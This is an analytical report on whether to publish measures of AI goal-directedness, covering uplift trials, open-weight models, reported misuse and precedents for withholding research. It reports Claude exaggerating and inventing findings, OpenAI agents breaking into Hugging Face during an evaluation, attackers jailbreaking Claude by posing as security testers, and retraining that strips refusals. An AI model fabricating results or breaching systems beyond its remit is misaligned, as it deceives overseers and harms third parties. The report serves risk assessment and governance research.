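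The researchers randomly assigned the 153 participants to two groups. If participants had chosen their own group, the keenest users of AI might also have been the quickest learners, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of AI from differences between the participants. One group of 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 formed the control group.

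The control group had internet access, including search engines, textbooks and videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The comparison shows what the models add to resources people already have. A control group with no resources would have made the models look far more useful than they are.

Before the participants started, the researchers registered the main outcome, which was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. This stopped them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. If a tool has no effect, five independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

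Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people and the AI achieved something together or the people merely passed on the AI's answer. They express the result as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled performance. If nobody in the control group succeeds but somebody with the AI does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has made something possible that wasn't before.

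In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The people with AI did slightly worse (a ratio of completion rates of 0.79), but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the control group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI did better on 21. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the physical techniques.

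### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "safe"

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. We should expect an interval this wide when only nine people out of 153 succeed.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent in the control group and 40 per cent in the group with AI. They later calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from the control group's actual 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

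To show that a tool is safe, researchers have to decide in advance how much uplift would be too much, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Statisticians call this equivalence testing, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend it whenever a trial finds no significant difference. They also want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, such as a fivefold increase.

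By that standard, the trial was more informative than its main result suggests. The interval lies entirely below 5, which is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to complete these tasks, though Hong and colleagues cannot rule out a doubling.

The result also may not hold for newer models or other users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, because models keep improving and people are learning to use them better. Their participants were novices who did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials from outside.

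### Help with building AI

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks. Eight concern biological, chemical or similar weapons, one concerns cybersecurity, and none concerns building a dangerous AI system.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues is closer to the subject. It tested what AI agents can do alone and did not compare people working with and without help, so it is not an uplift trial. The researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, which the agents had not seen, and asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the results as if for a leading conference. One paper was about the structure of language models' personas and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when data no longer resemble the data a model was designed for.

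The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the agents tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something new. The papers received scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

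Two case studies cannot show how agents would do on AI research in general. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which might have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. They have released the reviews for others to check. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

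If the pattern holds, publication matters more, because agents like these could turn a published agency measure into working code but would have trouble devising a good one themselves.

A measure also turns an open-ended research problem, such as making a model more persistent, into a task with a score, such as raising the model's GD. AI agents are much better at scored tasks than at open-ended ones. Kirgis and colleagues mention several experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster.

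However, a bad actor can get a score without an agency measure. An agent could work in the same way on raising the share of long tasks that a model completes. GD would help only if the agent found better training methods with it than with the completion rate.

Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations. In a minor result from the persona project, the agent fine-tuned models on only the style of such answers, and the bad behaviour did not spread. A reviewer rejected the paper that reported this, so the result deserves little weight. If it is right, though, someone could train a model to look more dangerous on a superficial measure without making it more dangerous.

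### What a trial of an agency measure would need

Neither MacDermott and colleagues nor Everitt and colleagues tested how much their measure helps someone train a more goal-directed model. The claim that it adds little risk is therefore based on argument rather than on their experimental results.

Researchers could compare teams with and without the measure by giving them all a harmless goal, such as making a model finish long office tasks. All the teams could use ordinary rewards and completion rates. Researchers would have to compare the teams' success on tasks that no team had trained on, not their GD scores, because the teams with the measure would have been training to raise that score.

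Human teams are expensive, and a trial with a yes-or-no outcome would need many of them. If 20 per cent of teams succeeded without the measure and 40 per cent with it, researchers would need about 130 teams in each group to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the difference. AI agents could replace some of the teams, since they can do the engineering. If the outcome were a score instead of a yes or no, and the measure raised it by one standard deviation, about 26 runs in each group would be enough. At the $3,000 of credit that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent, the 52 runs would cost about $156,000, plus the cost of training the models.

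Measures that are already public are also harder to test. Hong and colleagues could block chatbots for their control group, but a coding assistant may have learned about GD in training and could suggest it to a team that was not supposed to have it. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished papers. The best time to test an agency measure is also before publication, when the result can still affect the decision to publish.

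The trial would itself carry some risk, because if the measure worked, the researchers would have a more persistent model and a tested method for training others. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes review the methods of sensitive uplift studies before they begin, and keep their plans and data in repositories with controlled access. The trial's researchers could then publish the size of the uplift without the training method, which would help others judge how cautious to be with the next measure.

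## What reported misuse and open models show about existing barriers

MacDermott and colleagues' defence of publishing MEG assumes that bad actors already have what they need to train a harmful system: a capable model to start from, computing power, people who know how to train models, suitable data, and software that lets the model act. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the model and the software are easy to get, while skilled people and suitable data are scarcer.

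### A model to start from

Bad actors do not have to train a capable model from scratch, because several companies release open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

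The average lag rises to six months if an open-weight model counts as catching up only when its estimated score is strictly higher than the closed model's. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lag of about a year, using data that Epoch published in 2025.

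The lag is similar for cyberattacks. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber abilities. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

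One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep planning over a long task. Everitt and colleagues designed GD to answer a similar question, so someone trying to improve an open-weight model for such attacks might find it useful.

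Built-in refusals are a weak barrier. In *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, The Next Web describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Developers are trying to make open-weight models resist harmful retraining, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred retraining steps.

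### Computing power, skill, data and tools

Downloading a model avoids the need to train it, which takes most of the computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of the open-weight model in the maze experiments. Running a model costs very little by comparison. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either of the two Claude models. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

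Teaching a large model new abilities costs more than running it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied how dangerous GPT-OSS-120B could become in the hands of an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. Most lone criminals couldn't afford that, but a state easily could.

They also assumed that the attacker had machine learning experts and good reinforcement learning software. The researchers worked at OpenAI and used its internal training system. It is unclear how many criminal groups employ people who could do the same. AI systems are making this skill less scarce. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did their own engineering, and according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments.

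Even OpenAI had trouble with training data. Wallace and colleagues used 264 practice challenges to train the model for cyberattacks. The challenges covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They add that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

A company that is short of data can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose between May and July 2026. A small group could hardly collect that many, although Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than such companies collected.

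Scaffolding, the software that lets a model take actions and keep track of a long task, is now the easiest ingredient to obtain after the model itself. Anthropic reports that publicly available frameworks reproduce much of what a state-sponsored group built for itself in 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B further, first to stop refusing harmful requests and then to do as well as possible at biology and cyberattacks. Removing the refusals was easy, and the model then answered almost every unsafe request. With a little tuning, it lost none of its general ability.

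Making the model more capable was harder. It improved on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it still could not find errors in laboratory procedures as well as human experts. It did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit.

The cyber training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and neither the model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the model's failures had little to do with cybersecurity. It misjudged time limits, underused hints, dropped promising approaches too soon, and guessed when it should have kept working.

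This matters for agency measures because several of these are failures of persistence, such as measuring a block once when sixteen measurements would be better. A bad actor with this model would have gained more from a way to make it persist than from more training in hacking. The claim that bad actors already have the means is therefore too strong for GD, because a method that made the model persist would have given them something new.

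But OpenAI's researchers had better resources than almost any bad actor and still did not close the gap. They rewarded the model for solving the challenges and tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. They suggest that the model already had so much training in agentic tasks that a little more made no difference. A persistence score might have shown them what to fix, or it might only have confirmed what they could already see in the model's logs.

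An attacker can also make up for the model's lack of persistence by running it repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. A well-resourced group could make that many attempts on its own computers, but doing so on a live system would probably expose the attack.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached the "High" level, at which OpenAI thinks a model could significantly widen existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to release it, so an outside review would have been more convincing. Even so, the researchers tried much harder to make the model dangerous than a developer does when it tests only the version it plans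 to publish.

The study is weaker evidence about the models people can download now. GPT-OSS-120B scores 140.8 on Epoch's capability index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Epoch describes a smaller gap, 8 points, as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

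The researchers also did not train the model to improve AI systems, the ability most relevant here. OpenAI tracks this ability in its models, but the researchers left it out because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that a little more training would not change that. Their study therefore does not show how much an open-weight model could help someone build a more dangerous one.

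### What bad actors have done with AI models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which breached a handful of the targets. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, and got it to comply by posing as legitimate security testers. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

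The group built software to connect Claude to ordinary, freely available hacking tools, but Anthropic does not report that the group trained or modified a model. The group gave the system a goal by writing instructions and dividing the work into tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe the same way of producing goal-directed behaviour. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results. A model with a higher MEG or GD score would not necessarily be more reliable.

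Other reported cases follow a similar pattern, with two exceptions.

| Case | What the actor did with AI models |
|---|---|
| Extortion, employment fraud and the sale of ransomware (reported August 2025) | Used Claude |
| Espionage by a Chinese state-sponsored group (reported November 2025) | Used Claude and built software around it |
| Espionage by a group that Anthropic links to the Russian state (reported September 2026) | Used Claude and automated much of its work |
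| A network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps (April 2026) | Used Claude for conversations and other models for smaller jobs |
| A platform that gave virologists hidden access to Claude (May 2026) | Used Claude and sent requests it would refuse to other models |
| Distillation by Chinese AI companies (2026) | Trained their own commercial models on Claude's answers |
| "Uncensored" versions of open-weight models | Modified models so that they refuse less |

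Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the August 2025 cases, one of which involved a criminal with only basic coding skills. The virologists may not be bad actors, since Anthropic says they are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

Both exceptions involve training, but in neither did a bad actor make a system more goal-directed in order to do harm. The companies accused of distillation wanted better products to sell. Wallace and colleagues cite the uncensored models as evidence that people modify the models they download, but this change makes a model more willing to answer, which is different from making it pursue a goal more strongly.

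Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five had misused Claude Code, and about two-thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the other parts of the risk score (0.28). Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future, as it did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

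These cases support publication, but for a slightly different reason from the one MacDermott and colleagues give. They argue that bad actors can train systems towards harmful goals, but the bad actors in these reports mostly did no such training. A state-sponsored group could probably have afforded to fine-tune an open-weight model, yet it used a company's model even though the company could detect the attack and ban its accounts. If such groups see so little need for training, a better training target would be of little use to them.

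That could change. They may have preferred Claude because it was better than anything they could download, and that advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up. The platform for virologists already switched models when Claude refused. Anyone who moves to an open-weight model can also modify it.

### What the reports can miss

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. No company can watch a group that downloads a model and trains it on private computers, so threat reports are most likely to miss the activity in which an agency measure would be useful. Guru and colleagues could also easily have missed a person who used Claude to help train a dangerous AI, because they selected accounts that had broken Anthropic's rules on cyber activity and sorted what those accounts did by type of attack.

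Anthropic also chooses which cases to describe, and says that those in its 2026 report are notable rather than typical. It has a commercial interest in how it presents them. A dramatic attack shows that its model is powerful, a disrupted one shows that its safeguards work, and an accusation of distillation damages a competitor. The reports may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check most of them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, for example, reports that security experts doubted the 80-90% figure.

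Anthropic does not report an agency measure in any of the cases in the table. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a report would have been if somebody had used one. Suppose we start with a 10 per cent chance that some group has trained a dangerous system with such a measure, and that a case like this would become public 5 per cent of the time. After hearing of no case, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.095

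So the estimate falls only from 10 to 9.5 per cent. If 80 per cent of such cases became public, it would fall to about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the true detection rate for private training is probably much closer to 5 per cent than to 80.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), an article on open-weight models, argues that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. This is slightly overstated. Catastrophes are hard to hide, so their absence is some evidence about the safety of the models released so far. It is much weaker evidence about whether people are quietly preparing for misuse, or about the safety of future models.

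### Where goal-directed systems have come from

The best-documented cases of AI systems pursuing goals in dangerous ways come from large commercial laboratories. One is the behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's cybersecurity test. Another was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. No bad actor had trained these systems to cause harm.

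This comparison is biased because laboratories test and report on their systems while criminals keep theirs private. But commercial laboratories also have the resources and customers for persistent agents. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation wanted similar capabilities. Anthropic says that Alibaba, for example, collected Claude's work on agentic and long tasks, and that a distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards.

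The evidence therefore supports Everitt and colleagues' worry about developers more strongly than MacDermott and colleagues' worry about bad actors. It does not show that an agency measure contributed to any of these systems, and laboratories have made their agents more persistent by ordinary methods.

Commercial progress also gives bad actors an alternative to training. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025, scores 146.5 on Epoch's index, about 5 points less than Kimi K2.6. A group that wanted a better agent than DeepSeek-V3.2 could have waited four months and downloaded Kimi K2.6, without researchers, training data or an agency measure. This depends on companies continuing to publish their strongest open-weight models. If they stopped, a method for improving an old model would be much more useful to a bad actor.

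## Cases in which researchers withheld, staged or published risky work

Withholding an agency measure protects people only if bad actors could not soon get the same help elsewhere. Researchers have faced similar choices about language models, toxic molecules and malicious software, and some recorded what they decided and why.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time, but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce disinformation, extremist propaganda or spam. OpenAI released the versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters in May, August and November. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that this staged release left time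 between versions to study their risks and benefits.

OpenAI made the decision itself, and many academics disliked it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports claims that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had chosen to stage their own releases. Any one of these groups could have ended the delay for everyone, the situation that the unilateralist's curse describes, but for six months nobody publicly released a full-size model.

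Others released larger language models between August and November, so by then holding back the last version could have prevented very little misuse. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

The delay produced some useful research. Cornell University researchers found that people rated the credibility of text from the largest version of GPT-2 at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest. This made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. But the research did not provide a reliable defence. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate to be useful. The detector it released in November detected about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, and OpenAI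 acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build such a model without its help.

Staged release suits a model that comes in several sizes, because people's use of a small version gives some warning about a larger one. A method for measuring agency has no smaller version to release first. Researchers could publish their findings first, the method later and efficient code last, but anyone who misused the method would probably do so on private computers, so the researchers would learn little by waiting between stages. They could make better use of the time by measuring how much the method would help someone build more dangerous AI.

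Researchers who published in stages would also have to keep the later stages secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights (the model's parameters), but the weights leaked after 12 days. A formula is even easier to leak, because anyone who understands it can pass it on from memory.

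### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxic molecules

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that a safety score could be used in reverse, which is similar to the worry about agency measures. They changed the scoring of a drug-design model to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, the model produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. The molecules included known chemical weapons and new structures that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

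The researchers made none of the molecules. They published the result as a warning and withheld operational details. They could not also withhold the idea, because the warning was that such a small change was enough. According to the review, the demonstration has been widely discussed, but its implications for governance are still being worked out.

The case shows that a score designed to keep a system safe can become a target for someone with the opposite aim. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous such misuse would be with a measure of agency, because Urbina and colleagues had a toxicity score that a computer could calculate quickly for huge numbers of molecules, whereas nobody can yet compute MEG for a large language model.

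In one respect, though, a workable agency measure could be more dangerous than a list of toxic molecules. Someone with the list still has to obtain the ingredients and make a molecule, while someone who trains a dangerous agent may only need to connect it to the internet once training ends.

### Secrecy by default in alignment research

The precedent closest in subject matter to agency measures is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI pursue the aims people intend. In November 2018, it announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them (MIRI, 2018). In much of its work, MIRI tried to find precise concepts for problems people understood only vaguely, as MEG does for goal-directedness.

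MIRI feared that a successful theory might also help people build more capable AI, and used two examples from mathematics to explain when this would happen. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and lower bound for every number, so users know how large an error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI wanted to share results like interval arithmetic as widely as possible. But it thought nobody could reliably tell in advance whether a new concept would also help make AI more capable, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

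MEG with a known goal looks more like interval arithmetic, because it rates behaviour that ordinary reward training can already produce. GD is harder to place because it could show a developer where training is needed, although it is not itself a training method. A general theory of how agency arises in neural networks would be much closer to probability theory, but the published measures are far from providing one.

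MIRI also had reasons for secrecy that had little to do with danger, so the policy is not evidence that it had found anything dangerous. Its researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider the consequences of every idea before mentioning it. They also expected to save time by not explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who had shown little interest in them.

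MIRI also expected that, under the policy, recruitment and fundraising would become harder, outside researchers would offer less useful criticism, and people working on the same problems elsewhere would get less help. It still predicted that its research would go faster overall.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's move to secrecy was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. But secrecy makes such data hard to collect, because outsiders cannot judge what the field would have done with results they have never seen. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy and communications its main focus because this now seemed the most promising way to serve its mission. The change presumably leaves MIRI with less technical research to keep secret, but it is not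 a judgment on whether secrecy was right.

The AI safety company Conjecture similarly feared that its research might speed up the arrival of highly capable AI. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) allows staff to discuss secret projects only with named people and private projects only with named groups, while anyone may know about public projects. A coordinator has access to everything, and the company dismisses anyone, including its leaders, who leaks deliberately.

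Conjecture justifies such narrow access with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. If each person's chance is 99 per cent, the combined chance is about 74 per cent.

Conjecture's policy allows a private project to be made public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was still looking for these outsiders when it published the policy. Requiring their approval would address a weakness of impact statements, in which only the people who want to publish judge the risk.

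Requiring every member to agree creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one member who wrongly thinks harmless results are dangerous can stop everyone from publishing them.

Under these rules, GD would probably have started as a secret, and MEG might have too, because Conjecture applies that level by default to any new project that could conceivably lead to more capable AI. But the policy concerns faster progress in AI capabilities, so it might not cover a way to make an existing model pursue harmful goals more persistently. Connor Leahy, the policy's coordinator, led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI.

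### The argument over publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to explain how it produces its output. They hope to detect deception and other dangers that the model's behaviour might not reveal. In 2023, people in the field debated whether their findings would do more to make AI safer or more capable.

Those who favour restraint argue that engineers can improve a system more easily once they understand it, and that nobody can take back a finding after publication. Most readers of a paper at a large machine learning conference are also more interested in building better models than in safety. Another argument, which applies directly to agency measures, is that models trained to pass a published test for deception may learn to pass it while deceiving people in ways it does not detect. Safety researchers might therefore keep some tests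 unpublished.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes a proposed language model design that drew on interpretability research, as an example of the first danger. It predicts that the design will probably not become the best available or speed up AI much, but still concludes that most good interpretability research should not be published. One design with little expected effect is weak support for such a broad rule.

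There is better evidence that interpretability can improve models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* attributes many fundamental improvements to sustained study of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate different parts of a text. But it counts these improvements as a success and encourages researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. The two writers agree that understanding models can make them more capable, and disagree about whether that is a reason to publish less.

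Supporters of publication say that making AI safe is probably too hard for a few closed groups. Publication lets newcomers join in, exposes mistakes and gives researchers a reason to check their work. Supporters also say that interpretability had so far contributed little to capabilities. This is only partly reassuring, because the methods may not yet have worked well enough to contribute much to either capabilities or safety. Better interpretability methods could increase both the benefit and the danger, as could better measures of agency.

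Some researchers think choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to publish, because a project whose results would be too dangerous to share is often not worth starting. Others suggest showing the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest. Under this approach, a tool that detects signs of a goal in a finished model would usually be a better candidate for publication than an explanation of which kinds of training produce strongly goal-directed models.

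Much of the field still publishes openly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a journal article that lists research questions, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organisation Apollo Research and several universities. We can't tell from this how much these organisations withhold, since a company can share its questions without sharing its most valuable answers.

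### Two decisions from 2026

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built malicious software that uses AI to adapt its attacks as it spreads between computers (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They tested it only on an isolated network. They feared that criminals could use their methods, but wanted to give other researchers credible evidence of the threat.

Before releasing the paper, the researchers sought guidance from their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. These conversations influenced how they contained the software, what they published and whom they would allow to see the rest. They left parts of the method out of the paper and restricted access to the code, agent settings and experimental data. For each detail, they considered how much removing it would hinder other researchers' understanding of the threat. They planned to publish the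 test environment and were working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request the software.

Guan and colleagues also limited the danger while developing the software. They left out improvements that would have made it harder to detect, except those they needed to show that the threat was credible. Researchers who measure agency could likewise choose not to develop efficient ways to train AI systems on their measures.

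Restricted access suits the worm better than it would suit an agency measure, because relatively few people need a working copy of malicious software to defend against it, while every auditor who wanted to use an agency measure would need the method. The restrictions also cannot hide that such a worm works, which may be the most useful fact for an attacker. It is too early to say whether the precautions made a difference.

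The second paper, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), measured how easily ordinary posts on public websites get cited by AI search engines, which answer questions using web pages as sources. The results could help someone decide where to plant misleading material. The researchers reported their findings to all ten platforms they studied, and six acknowledged the reports and said they would consider them in future improvements. The researchers then published their measurements but withheld the templates for writing posts and other tools that would make manipulation easier.

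They give three reasons for publishing: companies already sell this kind of manipulation, the measurements are probably more useful to defenders than to manipulators, and without the measurements nobody could tell how serious the problem is. The second reason is a judgement they did not test.

Liu and colleagues' first claim resembles MacDermott and colleagues' claim that bad actors can already train systems towards harmful goals, but Liu and colleagues collected evidence for theirs. They paid a company $14 to promote an invented topic, and one AI search engine cited the company's posts within an hour of their appearing. This single purchase shows that manipulators can buy the service, but not how often it works. Researchers who publish an agency measure could similarly support their own claim by checking what existing training methods achieve.

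Researchers who measure agency would find it harder to copy Liu and colleagues' disclosure to platforms. Liu and colleagues knew which ten companies could fix the problem, and those companies had good reason to want it fixed. AI developers are the companies best placed to act on an agency measure, but Everitt and colleagues worry that developers would use one to build more autonomous systems. Telling developers first would give them a head start over auditors.

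### What researchers hold back

In most of these cases, researchers published the idea and held back whatever would have saved others the work of carrying it out.

| Case | Who decided | What they held back | What they made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | The larger versions, for up to nine months | A paper and the smallest version |
| Toxic molecules | The researchers | Operational details | The idea and the result |
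| MIRI | MIRI | Most new results, including ideas | Results it chose to release |
| Conjecture | Project members, a coordinator and outside advisers | Work that might speed up AI progress | The policy, and projects cleared for release |
| AI-driven worm | The researchers, with advice from their university | Code, data and parts of the method | Evidence of the threat |
| AI search | The researchers | Templates and tools | Measurements |

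Starace and Soule also described their method for inferring an agent's motivations but withheld the training code. Researchers do this partly because they cannot warn of a danger without describing it, and partly because code and weights are easier to control than ideas. Conjecture notes that ideas are very hard to keep track of, and tries to confine them to particular projects or code repositories where it can.

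Withholding the weights made some sense for GPT-2, because training a large model was expensive and the weights would have been useful to people who could not train their own. Withholding the code for an agency measure would achieve much less, because the measure is mostly an idea.

Inventors of an agency measure would have to withhold the idea to keep it from skilled bad actors, as MIRI and Conjecture do with some of their ideas. Of the cases in this section, the effects of these two are the hardest for outsiders to judge.

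### What the public record leaves out

Work successfully kept secret leaves no public record. Conjecture's rules make this almost certain, because its staff are supposed to discuss secret projects aloud rather than in writing where possible, and ideally nobody without a need to know even learns how many exist.

The known cases may therefore give a misleading picture of how well secrecy works. Suppose that 25 groups withhold a risky result. Twenty say nothing about it, and 15 of them prevent some harm. The other five announce that they are withholding it, which attracts attention, and only one of them prevents any harm. Someone who studies only the public cases will conclude that withholding works 20 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 64 per cent (16 out of 25). Secrecy could also have achieved less than the public cases suggest, if most of the secret results were harmless or other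 people soon rediscovered them.

Even in a well-documented case, nobody can observe what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone misused GPT-2. The delay may have worked, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. Each explanation would support a different decision about the next model.

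The time gained by secrecy is easier to measure, as the replications of GPT-2 show. A team that withheld an agency measure could leave a sealed, dated description with a trusted third party, who would open it when somebody else published the same idea. The time between the two dates would show how long the secret had lasted, and other teams could use it to judge whether a similar delay would be worthwhile.

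## How dual-use AI research is assessed in practice

No single body decides whether an AI paper is safe to publish. A funder may review the proposal, a conference the manuscript, and an employer the code. Early reviewers can still change the research, but they have to guess its results. Once the results are known, reviewers can do little except decide who gets to see them.

### Before the work begins

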